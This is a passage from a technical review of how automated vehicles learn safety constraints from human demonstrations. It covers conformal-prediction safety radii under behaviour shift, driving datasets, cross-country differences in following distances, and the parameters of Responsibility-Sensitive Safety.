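For a simple filter, the intersection is dangerous because it has lost the margins that the filter relies on. A car following 6 metres behind its leader on the dry road satisfies the intersection. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the car hits the leader within 1.3 seconds, at a speed difference of more than 8 m/s.

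Engineers who want a filter could instead take the union, which forbids whatever any of the constraints forbids. This leaves enough room on both recorded roads, but not on the wet road with hard-braking leaders, where the union requires a gap of 38 metres and the car needs 64. The recordings included a slippery road and hard braking but never both together, and no combination of the two learned sets forbids gaps between 38 and 64 metres.

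Intersection also permits a harmless state that one group of demonstrators happened to avoid, if the program learned from another group that the state is allowed. But if each of five learned constraints wrongly allows 2 per cent of the dangerous states, their intersection may allow up to 10 per cent. Intersection also can't correct a habit that all the demonstrators share, so if everyone keeps 45 metres on every road, 45 metres remains the limit.

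### Choosing which conditions to record

Recording people in every kind of traffic would be expensive, and many of the recordings would add little. But recordings from a single environment leave the reward ambiguous, and Skalse and Abate show that for many models of behaviour, this ambiguity means that transfer cannot be guaranteed, however small the change in dynamics. Villin and colleagues' active method addresses this problem, but so far only for rewards.

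Their program chooses an environment by calculating how much the best behaviour there would change if its estimate of the reward were slightly different. A demonstration gives no information about a part of the reward if changing that part wouldn't affect the expert's behaviour. After an initial phase in which the program tries each environment in turn, the worst-case loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

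For an environment outside the available set, the guarantee has a second term. It covers the parts of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any available environment. Only a better choice of environments, not more demonstrations, can reduce this term.

The researchers tested this with ten artificial environments of 20 states each. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that the program had never seen. When the ten training environments differed from one another to varying degrees, the results were:

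| How the program learned | Worst loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 |
| Each environment in turn, then active choice | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn throughout | 19.6 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 20.0 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 24.4 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy, so inferring what people want does not guarantee better transfer. Actively choosing training environments lost almost all its advantage over taking them in turn when the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount (2.9 versus 3.2). The initial phase, which the proof requires, did not help in practice.

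In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as the fixed rotation did with 100. The program often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that she valued all reachable squares equally.

A similar approach could help explain the 45-metre gap. Engineers could put the same driver in a simulator, first behind a leader she knows brakes gently and then behind one she knows brakes hard. If she closes up to 20 metres behind the gentle leader, the other 25 metres were a reserve against hard braking. If she stays at 45 behind both, the gap probably reflects habit or taste. This would separate two explanations that ordinary recordings can't distinguish, but it would not reveal the true limit. Even for rewards, Villin and colleagues' guarantees include an additional error proportional to how far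 the expert is from optimal, and choosing the conditions cleverly doesn't remove it.

### The price of assuming the worst

All the methods that prepare for worse behaviour give up some performance. On a motorway, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose cars are 5 metres long and travel at 25 m/s, with the same reaction time and brakes as in the dry-road example:

| What the follower assumes about the leader | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
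|---|---|---|
| Brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 25 m | 3,000 |
| Brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 38 m | 2,100 |
| Brakes at up to 9.8 m/s² | 45 m | 1,800 |
| Can stop instantly | 77 m | 1,100 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few steps. Going from 6 to 9.8 m/s² cuts the lane's capacity by 40 per cent and covers nearly all the braking an ordinary car can do. Going on to an instant stop cuts the remaining capacity by almost 40 per cent and protects only against rare events, such as a leader hitting a stationary lorry.

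A wide enough range of assumed behaviour leaves the automated car with no permitted action. Suppose the rule also assumes that any driver in the next lane may move across at any moment and then brake at 8 m/s². The automated car must then stay 38 metres behind the nearest car ahead in that lane too. If the gaps between cars there are 30 metres, the nearest one ahead is always too close. The constraint then forbids every position, so it cannot help the car choose the least dangerous one.

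A program may also fail to find a safe policy when one exists. Many programs search by replacing the limit with a penalty of the right size. This works in an ordinary CMDP because the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the original, a property called strong duality. Ma's *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* shows that strong duality does not hold in general when the program has to prepare for the worst of several models. Methods that depend on it may therefore miss the best permitted policy, and the paper proposes an algorithm that works on the original problem without the penalty. Engineers who still use the older methods cannot tell from a failed search alone whether they assumed behaviour so extreme that no safe policy exists or the program missed one.

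## What if people change their behaviour because of the machine?

An automated car that stays 38 metres behind the car ahead leaves room for another car to move in. If a five-metre car moves into the middle of the gap, the automated car is only 16.5 metres behind it, less than half the distance needed among drivers who brake at up to 8 m/s². When the automated car drops back to 38 metres, the same space opens again. Human drivers who keep a 25-metre gap leave only 10 metres in front of and behind a car that moves in, so recordings of them may contain few such manoeuvres. Pedestrians who have learned that automated cars always yield may also step out sooner than they would in front of a human driver.

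These reactions to the machine are examples of policy-induced shift. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 address this or closely related kinds of shift using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. All their experiments are simulations, so they don't show how strongly real people react.

### Turning prediction errors into a safety radius

Suppose a program predicts where a pedestrian will be at each moment of the next five seconds. Engineers record 19 pedestrians who were not in its training data. For each one, they note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over the five seconds. They use the 18th smallest of these 19 errors, say 1.3 metres, as the safety radius.

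When a 20th pedestrian arrives, her error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, so she stays within 1.3 metres of her predicted path with a probability of 90 per cent. With N calibration errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the radius q is the error with rank

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the guarantee is

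P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

This works for any prediction program and any distribution of errors, but a poor program gets a large radius. Guaranteeing a low miss rate also takes a lot of data. For a miss rate of one in a thousand, engineers need at least 999 recordings. With fewer, the rank k is higher than the number of errors, so no finite radius has the guarantee.

The planner adds the radius to whatever distance it already has to keep. In the notation of Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, the rule is

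c(xₜ, ŷₜ) ≥ b + q,

where c is the distance between the car's position xₜ and the person's predicted position ŷₜ, and b is the minimum distance from the person herself. If b is 0.8 metres and q is 1.3, the car stays 2.1 metres from the predicted position. The person is at most 1.3 metres from there in 90 per cent of cases, so the car is then at least 0.8 metres from her.

The ranking argument requires the 20 pedestrians to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of their errors is equally likely. If the first 19 crossed in front of a slow car and the 20th meets one that is accelerating, her error may well be larger than all of theirs. Using the radius can also cause such a difference. The car takes a wider path to keep that distance, people react to the wider path, and the old errors no longer describe them. If engineers measure the errors again and update the radius, the car's path changes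 again.

### When the radius depends on itself

Suppose that when the car keeps a radius of r metres, people react so that it needs a radius of 1.0 + 0.4r metres to cover 90 per cent of them. The engineers start with a radius of 1.0 metres and replace it with the newly measured one after each round of driving. The last column shows the case where people react more strongly and the car needs 1.0 + 1.2r metres.

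| Update | Radius with a slope of 0.4 | Radius with a slope of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 1.40 m | 2.20 m |
| 2 | 1.56 m | 3.64 m |
| 3 | 1.62 m | 5.37 m |
| 4 | 1.65 m | 7.44 m |
| Eventually | 1.67 m | never settles |

With the weaker reaction, the radius settles where r = 1.0 + 0.4r, at 1.0/0.6 = 1.67 metres. With the stronger reaction, the required radius is always larger than the current one, so no radius is enough and the car's planner would eventually find no permitted path.

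Even when the radius settles, the car keeps too little distance before then. After the first update, it keeps 1.40 metres but needs 1.56. Starting from a large radius avoids this. A car that starts at 4 metres needs only 2.6, and once it reduces its distance to 2.6, it needs only 2.04.

A cautious start is not always safe, however, because people may become harder to predict as the car comes closer. Suppose that a car keeping a radius of r metres needs a radius of 2.4 − 0.4r metres to be safe. At 4 metres, it measures prediction errors of only 0.8 metres, because hardly anyone has to react to such a distant car. If it then reduces its radius to 0.8 metres, it needs 2.08 metres. This is the same mistake as recording only cautious drivers, since the car's own distance made people seem more predictable than they are at close range.

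### Updating until behaviour settles

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) turn the repeated updates into a procedure for vehicles that react to one another. The controlled vehicle drives with its current radii, one for each of the next ten time steps. The program then measures the prediction errors and moves each radius 80 or 90 per cent of the way to its new value. It repeats these steps until the radii hardly change.

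They prove that the process converges if two sensitivities multiply to less than 1:

L_MPC × L_CP < 1

L_MPC limits how far behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the radius, and L_CP limits how far the radius can shift for each unit of change in behaviour. Their product corresponds to the slope in the example, where 0.4 meets the condition and 1.2 does not. The coverage guarantee applies only at the point where behaviour stops changing.

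In the simulations, two or three vehicles started on a circle and had to cross it. In the two-vehicle runs, only one vehicle kept a safety radius, and the permitted miss rate was 15 per cent. In the three-vehicle runs, all the vehicles kept one, and the permitted miss rate was 10 per cent. A run succeeded if the controlled vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

| Calibration | Misses, two vehicles | Success, two vehicles | Misses, three vehicles | Success, three vehicles |
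|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, predictor retrained each time | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 per cent is the relative gain from 88.5 to 97.0 in the last column. The single calibration and the repeated methods used the same amount of calibration data: 1,000 journeys, which the repeated methods split into four rounds of 250.

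Calibrating the radius only once failed in opposite ways with two and three vehicles. With two, the radius was far too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. The other vehicle probably became easier to predict once the first one kept its distance, because it strayed less from its own path. With three, each vehicle made detours to stay outside the others' radii. The calibration data contained no such detours, and four in ten predictions missed.

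The guarantee covers only the end of the process, so the earlier rounds can be dangerous. With three vehicles and retraining, the miss rates over the four rounds were 71, 27, 12 and 7 per cent. With two vehicles and no retraining, the collision rate rose from zero in the first round to 6.5 per cent in the second, before falling to 0.5 per cent in the fourth. Collisions in a simulator are harmless, but a car company could hardly run the second round on a public road.

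In the three-vehicle version without retraining, the radii also began to swing again when Binny and Dixit let it run past its stopping point, especially when each update was large. Smaller updates can stop such swings. If the car needs 4 − 1.2r metres, full updates from a radius of 1.0 give 2.8, 0.64 and 3.23, while moving only halfway each time gives 1.90, 1.81 and 1.82. Smaller updates can't help in the runaway case of 1.0 + 1.2r, because no radius is large enough.

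### Leaving room for the next reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee after every update. Their program starts with a radius large enough to be safe, and before each change it allows for the most that people's reaction to that change could add to the errors:

r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|

Here q is the radius just measured, and κ limits how many metres the errors can grow for each metre of change in the radius. It is the product of two sensitivities, the planner's to the radius and people's to the planner. This approach builds on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which covers every disturbance up to a given size. In this case the disturbance is the car's own change of policy. When q is below the old radius, the smallest radius that qualifies is

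r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ).

In the example where people became less predictable at close range, the car kept a radius of 4 metres and measured a required radius of 0.8. With κ = 0.4, the formula gives (0.8 + 1.6)/1.4 = 1.71 metres. When the car keeps that radius, the required radius is also 1.71 metres, whereas the simple update to 0.8 left the car more than a metre short.

In the paper's tests, the method guaranteed with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of journeys under the next policy would stay within the radius. To allow for unrepresentative calibration data, it used the 939th smallest of 1,000 errors, where ordinary conformal prediction would have used the 901st. The 5 per cent risk of failure applies to each update separately, so the guarantee that every update in a long series will succeed is much weaker.

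In one test, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away as it approached, a reaction that the prediction program left out. The radius shrank from its starting value to about 0.78 metres and stayed there, with coverage at the 90 per cent target throughout. When the program updated the radius without the allowance for κ, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. Methods that calibrated only once kept a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell sharply. A pedestrian who backs away from a car can leave the predicted region on the safe side, so low coverage doesn't mean the car was about to hit anyone.

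In the other test, a quadcopter flew among five others. It began with a radius of 8 metres and measured errors of 1.31, so with κ set to 0.6 its next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82. By the fifth update the radius was down to about 1 metre, and the quadcopter made much better progress towards its goals. No quadcopters collided under any of the methods, including the simpler ones. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions alongside agents that did the same, so they reacted little to the changes, and the test can't show which method is safer.

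The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below one third, and the quadcopter test used nearly twice that. This matters less than it seems because the limit comes from updates that enlarge the radius, and a program that starts with a large radius will mostly shrink it. For updates that shrink the radius, the proof contains a milder bound. At κ = 0.6, each of these updates reduces the distance from the final value by at least a quarter, apart from sampling error.

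A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to supply κ. The paper derives a limit from the equations of motion, but this limit grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If small differences grow by 5 per cent per step, they are more than 11 times as large after 50 steps. Engineers could instead estimate κ by driving with several radii and comparing the reactions, but the estimate could be wrong. With real pedestrians, they would also have to vary the car's behaviour before they knew how much variation was safe.

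### When many machines update together

When a manufacturer has thousands of cars on the road, each car's new margin also changes the conditions for the others. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) studies this problem in teams of cooperating robots. Each type of robot has its own margin, and the robots update these margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. A whole mission counts as one calibration example, because robots that work together make related errors.

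This method also guarantees coverage after every update, given a limit on how much the errors change in response. If no new margin qualifies, the robots return to the first, cautious one, which the method assumes is safe. The guarantee applies to the mission as a whole, so a mission may count as successful despite some failures. In a target-tracking task, four out of five robots had to stay within their margins in 90 per cent of missions, so the guarantee for a robot picked at random is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent.

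In a test with ground and aerial robots moving in formation around obstacles, the method reduced the margins and kept coverage above 90 per cent. When the researchers set the reaction limit to zero, coverage fell below the target after the first update and more robots hit obstacles. When each robot updated alone, coverage for the aerial robots also fell below the target after the fifth update. If this carries over to traffic, manufacturers who calibrate their cars separately could invalidate one another's margins even if each has sound data.

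The limits in that test were about 10, so progress is slow. With a single margin and κ = 10, the formula moves the margin only one eleventh of the way from its old value to the measured one. But the method needs much less calibration data. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000 missions per update, while the formula in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needs about 1.5 million journeys.

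### Reactions that build up over time

All three methods assume that people's behaviour depends on what the machine is doing now. They allow for a pedestrian who moves aside because a car is close. But if she grows bolder over six months of meeting cars that give way, her behaviour changes even though the cars' policy has not. A limit on how much people react to the latest update doesn't cover this change, and even a radius that had settled can become too small.

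Adaptive conformal prediction copes better with gradual change. It widens the radius after a miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so it can keep the long-run miss rate near 10 per cent even if people never stop changing. Cherenson and Panagou place AdaptNC, a recent method that also adapts how it measures errors, in this group. However, the long-run rate is an average, so misses can cluster. At a rate of 10 per cent, 1,000 encounters would include 100 misses, which could all happen in the week after a new habit spreads.

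Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, want a guarantee for the current conditions rather than an average one. They assume that something observable, such as traffic density, indicates how people are behaving. A generative model learns how prediction errors vary with that quantity. When the car observes a new value, the model generates artificial errors for that value, and the program calculates a radius from them. It then adds a correction for the difference between artificial and real errors. For example, if no artificial error differs from the corresponding real one by more than 0.2 metres, adding 0.2 metres to the radius is enough.

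The tests used ten simulated versions of a two-lane corridor, five of which the model had not been trained on. Each version had two oncoming or neighbouring road users, and the observable quantity was how fast those road users moved sideways. When the car planned its whole path in advance, the artificial errors did not prevent safety violations without the correction. Once the correction was added, coverage met the 90 per cent target in all ten versions and safety was nearly perfect. Frequent replanning also reduced collisions for the weaker methods, even where their coverage was poor.

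The guarantee applies as soon as conditions change, if the correction is large enough and the planner can find a path. It doesn't cover changes the car causes, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work. The method could conceivably be extended by treating the car's own following distance as the observable quantity and generating errors for a distance the car has not tried yet. The model would first need recordings at several distances, and extrapolating beyond them would be as risky as it is with human drivers.

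### Combining the radius with a learned constraint

These four methods protect the machine against errors in predicting people, but none of them learns a constraint. Engineers supply the distance b that the machine has to keep. A limit learned from demonstrations could replace b. In the rule c ≥ b + q, b would then come from the demonstrations, and conformal prediction would supply q, the allowance for how far the person may be from where the program expects her.

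A radius that covers the prediction error can't correct a bad limit. Suppose the car learned a 25-metre gap among leaders who braked at up to 6 m/s² and now follows one who brakes at 8 m/s². Over a two-second prediction, the harder braking puts the leader 4 metres behind her expected position. A radius that covers this error increases the gap to 29 metres, but the car needs 38, because most of the difference in the leader's position arises after the prediction ends. If only one leader in a thousand brakes that hard, a radius with 90 per cent coverage may not allow for her harder braking at all.

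Cautious demonstrators create the opposite problem. Part of their 45-metre gap may be their own allowance for what other drivers might do. If so, engineers who learn b from these drivers and then add q count the same uncertainty twice. More drivers also cut in when the gap is longer, which makes the traffic harder to predict and raises q further. Engineers who later correct b should therefore treat the correction as a change of policy and measure the errors again, even if the correction makes the car less cautious and the old radius looked generous.

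The car collects new prediction errors whenever it drives, so q can follow changes in people's behaviour as they get used to the car. But the limit b still comes from demonstrations recorded before the car arrived. Recording new demonstrations from human drivers may not bring b up to date, because other people may treat a human driver differently from an automated car.

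## What does this mean for safety rules on the road and in similar settings?

A limit learned from real traffic depends on whose driving was recorded. Several of the studies described so far use one of two public datasets. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) flew a camera drone beside motorways around Cologne in 2017 and 2018 and filmed 110,000 vehicles at six places. Hardly any driver can have noticed the drone, so the driving is natural, and the positions are accurate to about ten centimetres. But they flew for 16.5 hours in total, always in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so the data include no driving in rain or darkness. Each stretch of road was about 420 metres long, so a typical vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds, which is too short to show whether a driver who keeps her distance always does so.

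The other dataset covers 640 metres of the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. Cameras on a 36-storey building filmed the road from 7:50 to 8:35 in the morning on 15 June 2005, while congestion built up, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007). A limit learned from it describes one rush hour more than twenty years ago. Krajewski and colleagues also note that some of the paths in the raw data collide although the cars did not, and that some speeds and accelerations make no physical sense. These errors make it harder to learn from the data how hard people brake.

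### Limits learned from these recordings

Liu and colleagues built their motorway benchmark on the Cologne data, with artificial demonstrators among real traffic. Their minimum gap of 20 metres is short for a motorway. At the average speed in the data, around 30 m/s, it gives only 0.7 seconds, while the usual advice to stay two seconds behind would require 60 metres. They tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but an agent that knew the limit often drove off the road to keep to it, probably because the recorded traffic left it too little room. Speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s failed too, because in many scenarios the car started out faster than that. The habits of the surrounding drivers therefore determined which limits the researchers could test.

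The four methods the researchers compared broke even the shorter limit on 19 to 41 per cent of journeys. The method that broke it least often adds a penalty to the reward, and its car left the road much more often than the others. Real drivers would make the task harder, since some would break any limit the engineers had in mind. When they mixed violations into the demonstrations for simulated robots, the researchers found that the learned policies broke the limit significantly more often.

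In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) learned a constraint from human drivers on US 101. They used the usual learning loop but replaced reinforcement learning with a planner. In each round, the planner chose from 91 candidate paths (7 lateral positions at 13 speeds each), favoring a smooth path close to the speed limit and the car's own lane.

With the finished constraint, the planner's path led to a collision in 0.5 per cent of cases and off the road in 0.3 per cent. In another 1.6 per cent, the planner found no permitted path, and Rezaee and Yadmellat call the constraint "rather restrictive". Their program represents the scene as a 64-metre strip of road with the car in the middle, so its view extends only 32 metres ahead. That may be enough in rush-hour traffic, but the program could not have learned the 38-metre gap that the braking example required.

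As in the benchmark, the other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the automated car does. Rezaee and Yadmellat argue that this does little harm once training is complete, because the planner then drives much like the recorded driver, to whom the other drivers had already reacted. This argument is reasonable for the US 101 at rush hour, but it no longer works when the car drives among people other than those recorded, who may react differently even to the same driving.

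### How much drivers differ

Driving behavior can differ greatly between places. *Calibrating Car-Following Models on Urban Expressways for Chinese Drivers* fits five standard models to 2,100 periods of car-following in Shanghai. In one of the models, the time gap that drivers aim for is a third of that in an American study. This ratio is rough, because the desired gap is a model parameter rather than a direct measurement, and even the best of the five models had an error of 24 per cent. The paper also finds that the shorter gaps let Shanghai's expressways carry more traffic, and it concludes that components of intelligent vehicles need recalibrating before they can work in China.

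Drivers in China aren't necessarily bolder in every situation. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024), a review, reports that drivers on main roads there commonly slow down to let others in from a side road, even when they have the right of way. Self-reports from four other countries are also mixed. Greek and Swedish drivers said they ignored the speed limit on residential roads less often than Turkish and Finnish drivers, but on motorways Greek and Turkish drivers reported ignoring it least. A car that moves from one country to another may therefore need both a shorter following distance and a more patient rule for merging.

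Recordings from different countries can also differ for reasons unrelated to the drivers. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the Cologne data with highway recordings from China and the United States. Speeds are mostly between 15 and 45 m/s in Germany and below 25 m/s in the other two countries. The researchers attribute the differences to driving culture, but congestion could explain much of them. They also group drivers as conservative, moderate or aggressive by speed and acceleration. The conservative group in the Chinese data averages 2.3 m/s (about 8 km/h), which on a highway suggests a traffic jam rather than careful driving.

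Even the same driver is not consistently cautious. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) fits a model to 487 episodes of close following by 56 people in a driving simulator. The middle 80 per cent of drivers preferred gaps of 1.0 to 2.4 seconds, or 25 to 60 metres at 25 m/s, with a median of 1.6 seconds. But differences between drivers accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation that the model's other factors left unexplained. Differences between drives by the same person accounted for 29 per cent, and differences between episodes within a single drive accounted for 55 per cent. The share for drivers is uncertain, ranging from 9 to 37 per cent over ten calibrations.

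This weakens the methods that sort demonstrators into cautious and bold groups, because most of the variation would remain within each group. It is also mildly encouraging, because if a driver who stays well back at one moment follows more closely a few minutes later, a long enough recording may show driving closer to her real limit than a short one can.

The same study shows why it matters which statistic a program learns. Liu and colleagues write that people tend to keep larger distances from trucks. In the simulator, once drivers were following closely, the median gap was almost the same behind trucks (1.61 seconds) as behind cars (1.57 seconds). But drivers spent 39 per cent of their time following trucks within three seconds of the vehicle ahead, compared with 56 per cent for cars. A program that learns typical driving would find a clear difference between trucks and cars, but one that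 looks for the shortest gap people accept might find none.

### Moving a trained driver to another city

According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), developers usually handle local differences by collecting new human driving data in each target city and retraining the program on it. The paper describes this process as slow and expensive, and as a reason automated cars still spread city by city.

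Some extra training seems necessary. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports tests of a program trained only on recordings from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01 per cent in Boston, but 0.10, 0.45 and 0.51 per cent in three parts of Singapore. A method that adjusts the program while it drives removed between 8 and 46 per cent of the increase. We can't tell from these figures how much of the increase was due to other drivers, because Singapore also has different roads and people drive on the left there.

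*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) hints that local driving habits matter. The researchers trained a model that processes images and text on 200,000 samples from China, then tested it in Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and elsewhere. It still described the scenes well but was less reliable at predicting what a driver should do. The paper attributes this to differences in local traffic conventions.

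Adapting a program may need surprisingly little local data. Lu, Shen and colleagues split a model of driving into a part that all drivers share and a part specific to each country. They learned both parts from German data, then kept the shared part and refitted only the local one. They judged the result by time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. The table shows how far each model's distribution of these times was from that of local drivers:

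| Model | Error in China | Error in the US |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| German model, refitted on 1.33% (China) or 2.2% (US) of the local data | 1.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Separate model trained on 30% of the local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Separate model trained on 80% of the local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

The comparison with the separate models is not quite fair, because they use a different kind of neural network. The gain from refitting is more convincing, although it didn't appear in every measure. In the US, the unchanged model's error in acceleration was slightly lower than the refitted one's.

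A safety limit has to state what nobody should do, so resemblance to local drivers is the wrong test for it. A program that learns what those drivers usually do, and reproduces their times to collision perfectly, will also reproduce the risks they take.

*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues for country-specific tuning, for reasons closely related to the question of cautious demonstrators. It argues that defensive driving may work well in cautious surroundings but much worse in aggressive ones, and vice versa. It proposes having experts rate possible paths and learning a separate reward for each country from the ratings. It doesn't say how many ratings this would take or who would be responsible for maintaining the reward. A learned reward would also have the same weaknesses as penalties, so it could hardly replace a limit on following distance.

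### The formula for a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules behind the braking example, keeps the physics apart from the assumptions about people. The company Mobileye proposed it to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash, which is a weaker promise than never being in one. The braking example used a simplified formula for the following distance. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the full version, which in the same notation is

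gap = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L).

The follower and the leader can now have different speeds, v_F and v_L, and a is the most the follower might accelerate while it reacts. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that b_F is the hardest braking that is still comfortable for the follower, while b_L is the leader's hardest emergency braking. If the automated car is the follower, b_L is the only assumption about another person's behavior. If it is the leader, the reaction time and comfortable braking of the driver behind also matter.

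*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes b_L as the maximum braking that is "reasonable and foreseeable". It adds that such assumptions set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". The same formula can therefore be used everywhere, but somebody has to choose its numbers for each place.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives starting values for its RSS software, which Intel describes as open for discussion. The reaction time is set at 1 second for the automated car and 2 seconds for other drivers. Every vehicle may accelerate at up to 3.5 m/s², must be able to brake at 4 m/s² and may brake at up to 8 m/s². The braking values are rules of thumb from German driving schools. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² and questions whether a regulation could or should hold drivers to less.

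With these values and both cars at 25 m/s, the required gap depends on b_L as follows:

| Hardest braking by the leader | Gap needed | The same gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 2.0 s |
| 6 m/s² | 76 m | 3.0 s |
| 8 m/s² (Intel's value) | 89 m | 3.6 s |
| 12 m/s² | 102 m | 4.1 s |

German drivers also learn to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h. This is always a gap of 1.8 seconds, the same gap that the cautious drivers kept in the earlier example. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) it is 45 metres, about half of what the formula requires with Intel's values. So even drivers who follow the official advice carefully would break the formula's rule all the time, and a minimum distance learned from them would be far shorter.

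Much of the difference comes from assumptions about the automated car rather than about other people. If the following car is assumed to hold its speed while it reacts, the distance falls from 89 metres to 64. Intel considered using the car's actual planned motion in this way but decided against it, partly because the car might speed up unintentionally, for example on a slope. Intel also warns that a large difference between the two braking values makes a car too defensive for dense traffic. Koopman and colleagues similarly warn that few people would want to use a car that keeps the distance needed on an icy hill when the road is dry and flat.

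### Fitting the formula to local drivers

Researchers have started to adjust responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) with recordings of human driving. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested RSS on 6,146 car-following situations from Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes, and found the original formula too conservative. The researchers replaced the following car's maximum acceleration with its actual acceleration one time step earlier, and added a small gap for when the cars are standing still.

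Cars with the modified formula drove faster and left less space than those with the original. RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes less severe than they had been with the human driver. With one of the two controllers, the modified formula raised the average shortest time to collision in most of these near-crashes from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds. The modification concerns only the automated car, whose own acceleration can be known wherever it drives, so there is little reason to expect the modification to stop working in another city.

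Changing b_L to suit local drivers is riskier. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic prediction system, shows how a program might do it automatically. It infers RSS values, including braking limits, from the past movements of surrounding vehicles to make its predictions more realistic and less conservative. But drivers rarely brake as hard as they can. If a car used this method to set its own following distance, and nobody nearby had braked harder than 4 m/s², the table gives a gap of 50 metres. If the car in front then braked at 8 m/s², the gap would be 39 metres too short by the same formula.

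Recordings that include dangerous moments are better evidence for this parameter. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) calibrates the model on both safe and safety-critical driving and evaluates it on data from Los Angeles. The American industry group IAM has a project, *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, to choose values for a set of safety measures from existing US recordings. Values chosen this way would describe American drivers and, judging by the Shanghai figures, may not suit other countries.

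The simulators that engineers use to test safety rules also need local calibration. *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation* (2022) discusses a Chinese study that used VISSIM, a traffic simulator whose default driver behaviour was based on recordings from the German autobahn. The defaults did not fully transfer to China, and the results improved significantly after the researchers calibrated merging sections separately. A car could therefore pass every simulated test because the simulated drivers around it behave like German drivers instead of local ones.

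### What standards and regulations fix

Published standards leave much of this choice open. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, that a safety model has to include in common situations, but it doesn't prescribe their values. A developer could take the values from physics, local recordings or a learned safety concept like that of Leung and colleagues. Two cars could therefore follow the standard and still keep very different distances from other road users.

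UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 for cars that keep their lane automatically, is more specific. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The car must also avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. In one model of this driver, used for cases where another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

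This yardstick fixes how well the automated car must respond, but not how other drivers behave. If drivers in some city cut in so closely that even the model driver would crash, those collisions count as unpreventable. As traffic got rougher, more collisions would be excused, and the car would not have to leave more room beforehand. A real careful and competent driver would get used to the city and adjust her driving before anyone cut in.

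### People on foot

The same problem occurs where vehicles share space with pedestrians, but the differences between places are not always large. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) compares the gaps in traffic that pedestrians accept when crossing a road. As the waiting time rose from 5 to 25 seconds, the accepted gap rose from 5.9 to 6.2 seconds in Germany and from 6.1 to 6.4 seconds in Japan. The two countries therefore differed by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than three metres.

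The two groups differed more in how they waited, with the Japanese pedestrians letting more gaps pass and tending to wait longer. A car trained in Japan to predict whether a pedestrian will stay at the kerb might be wrong in Germany, even though a limit on the gap itself would transfer well.

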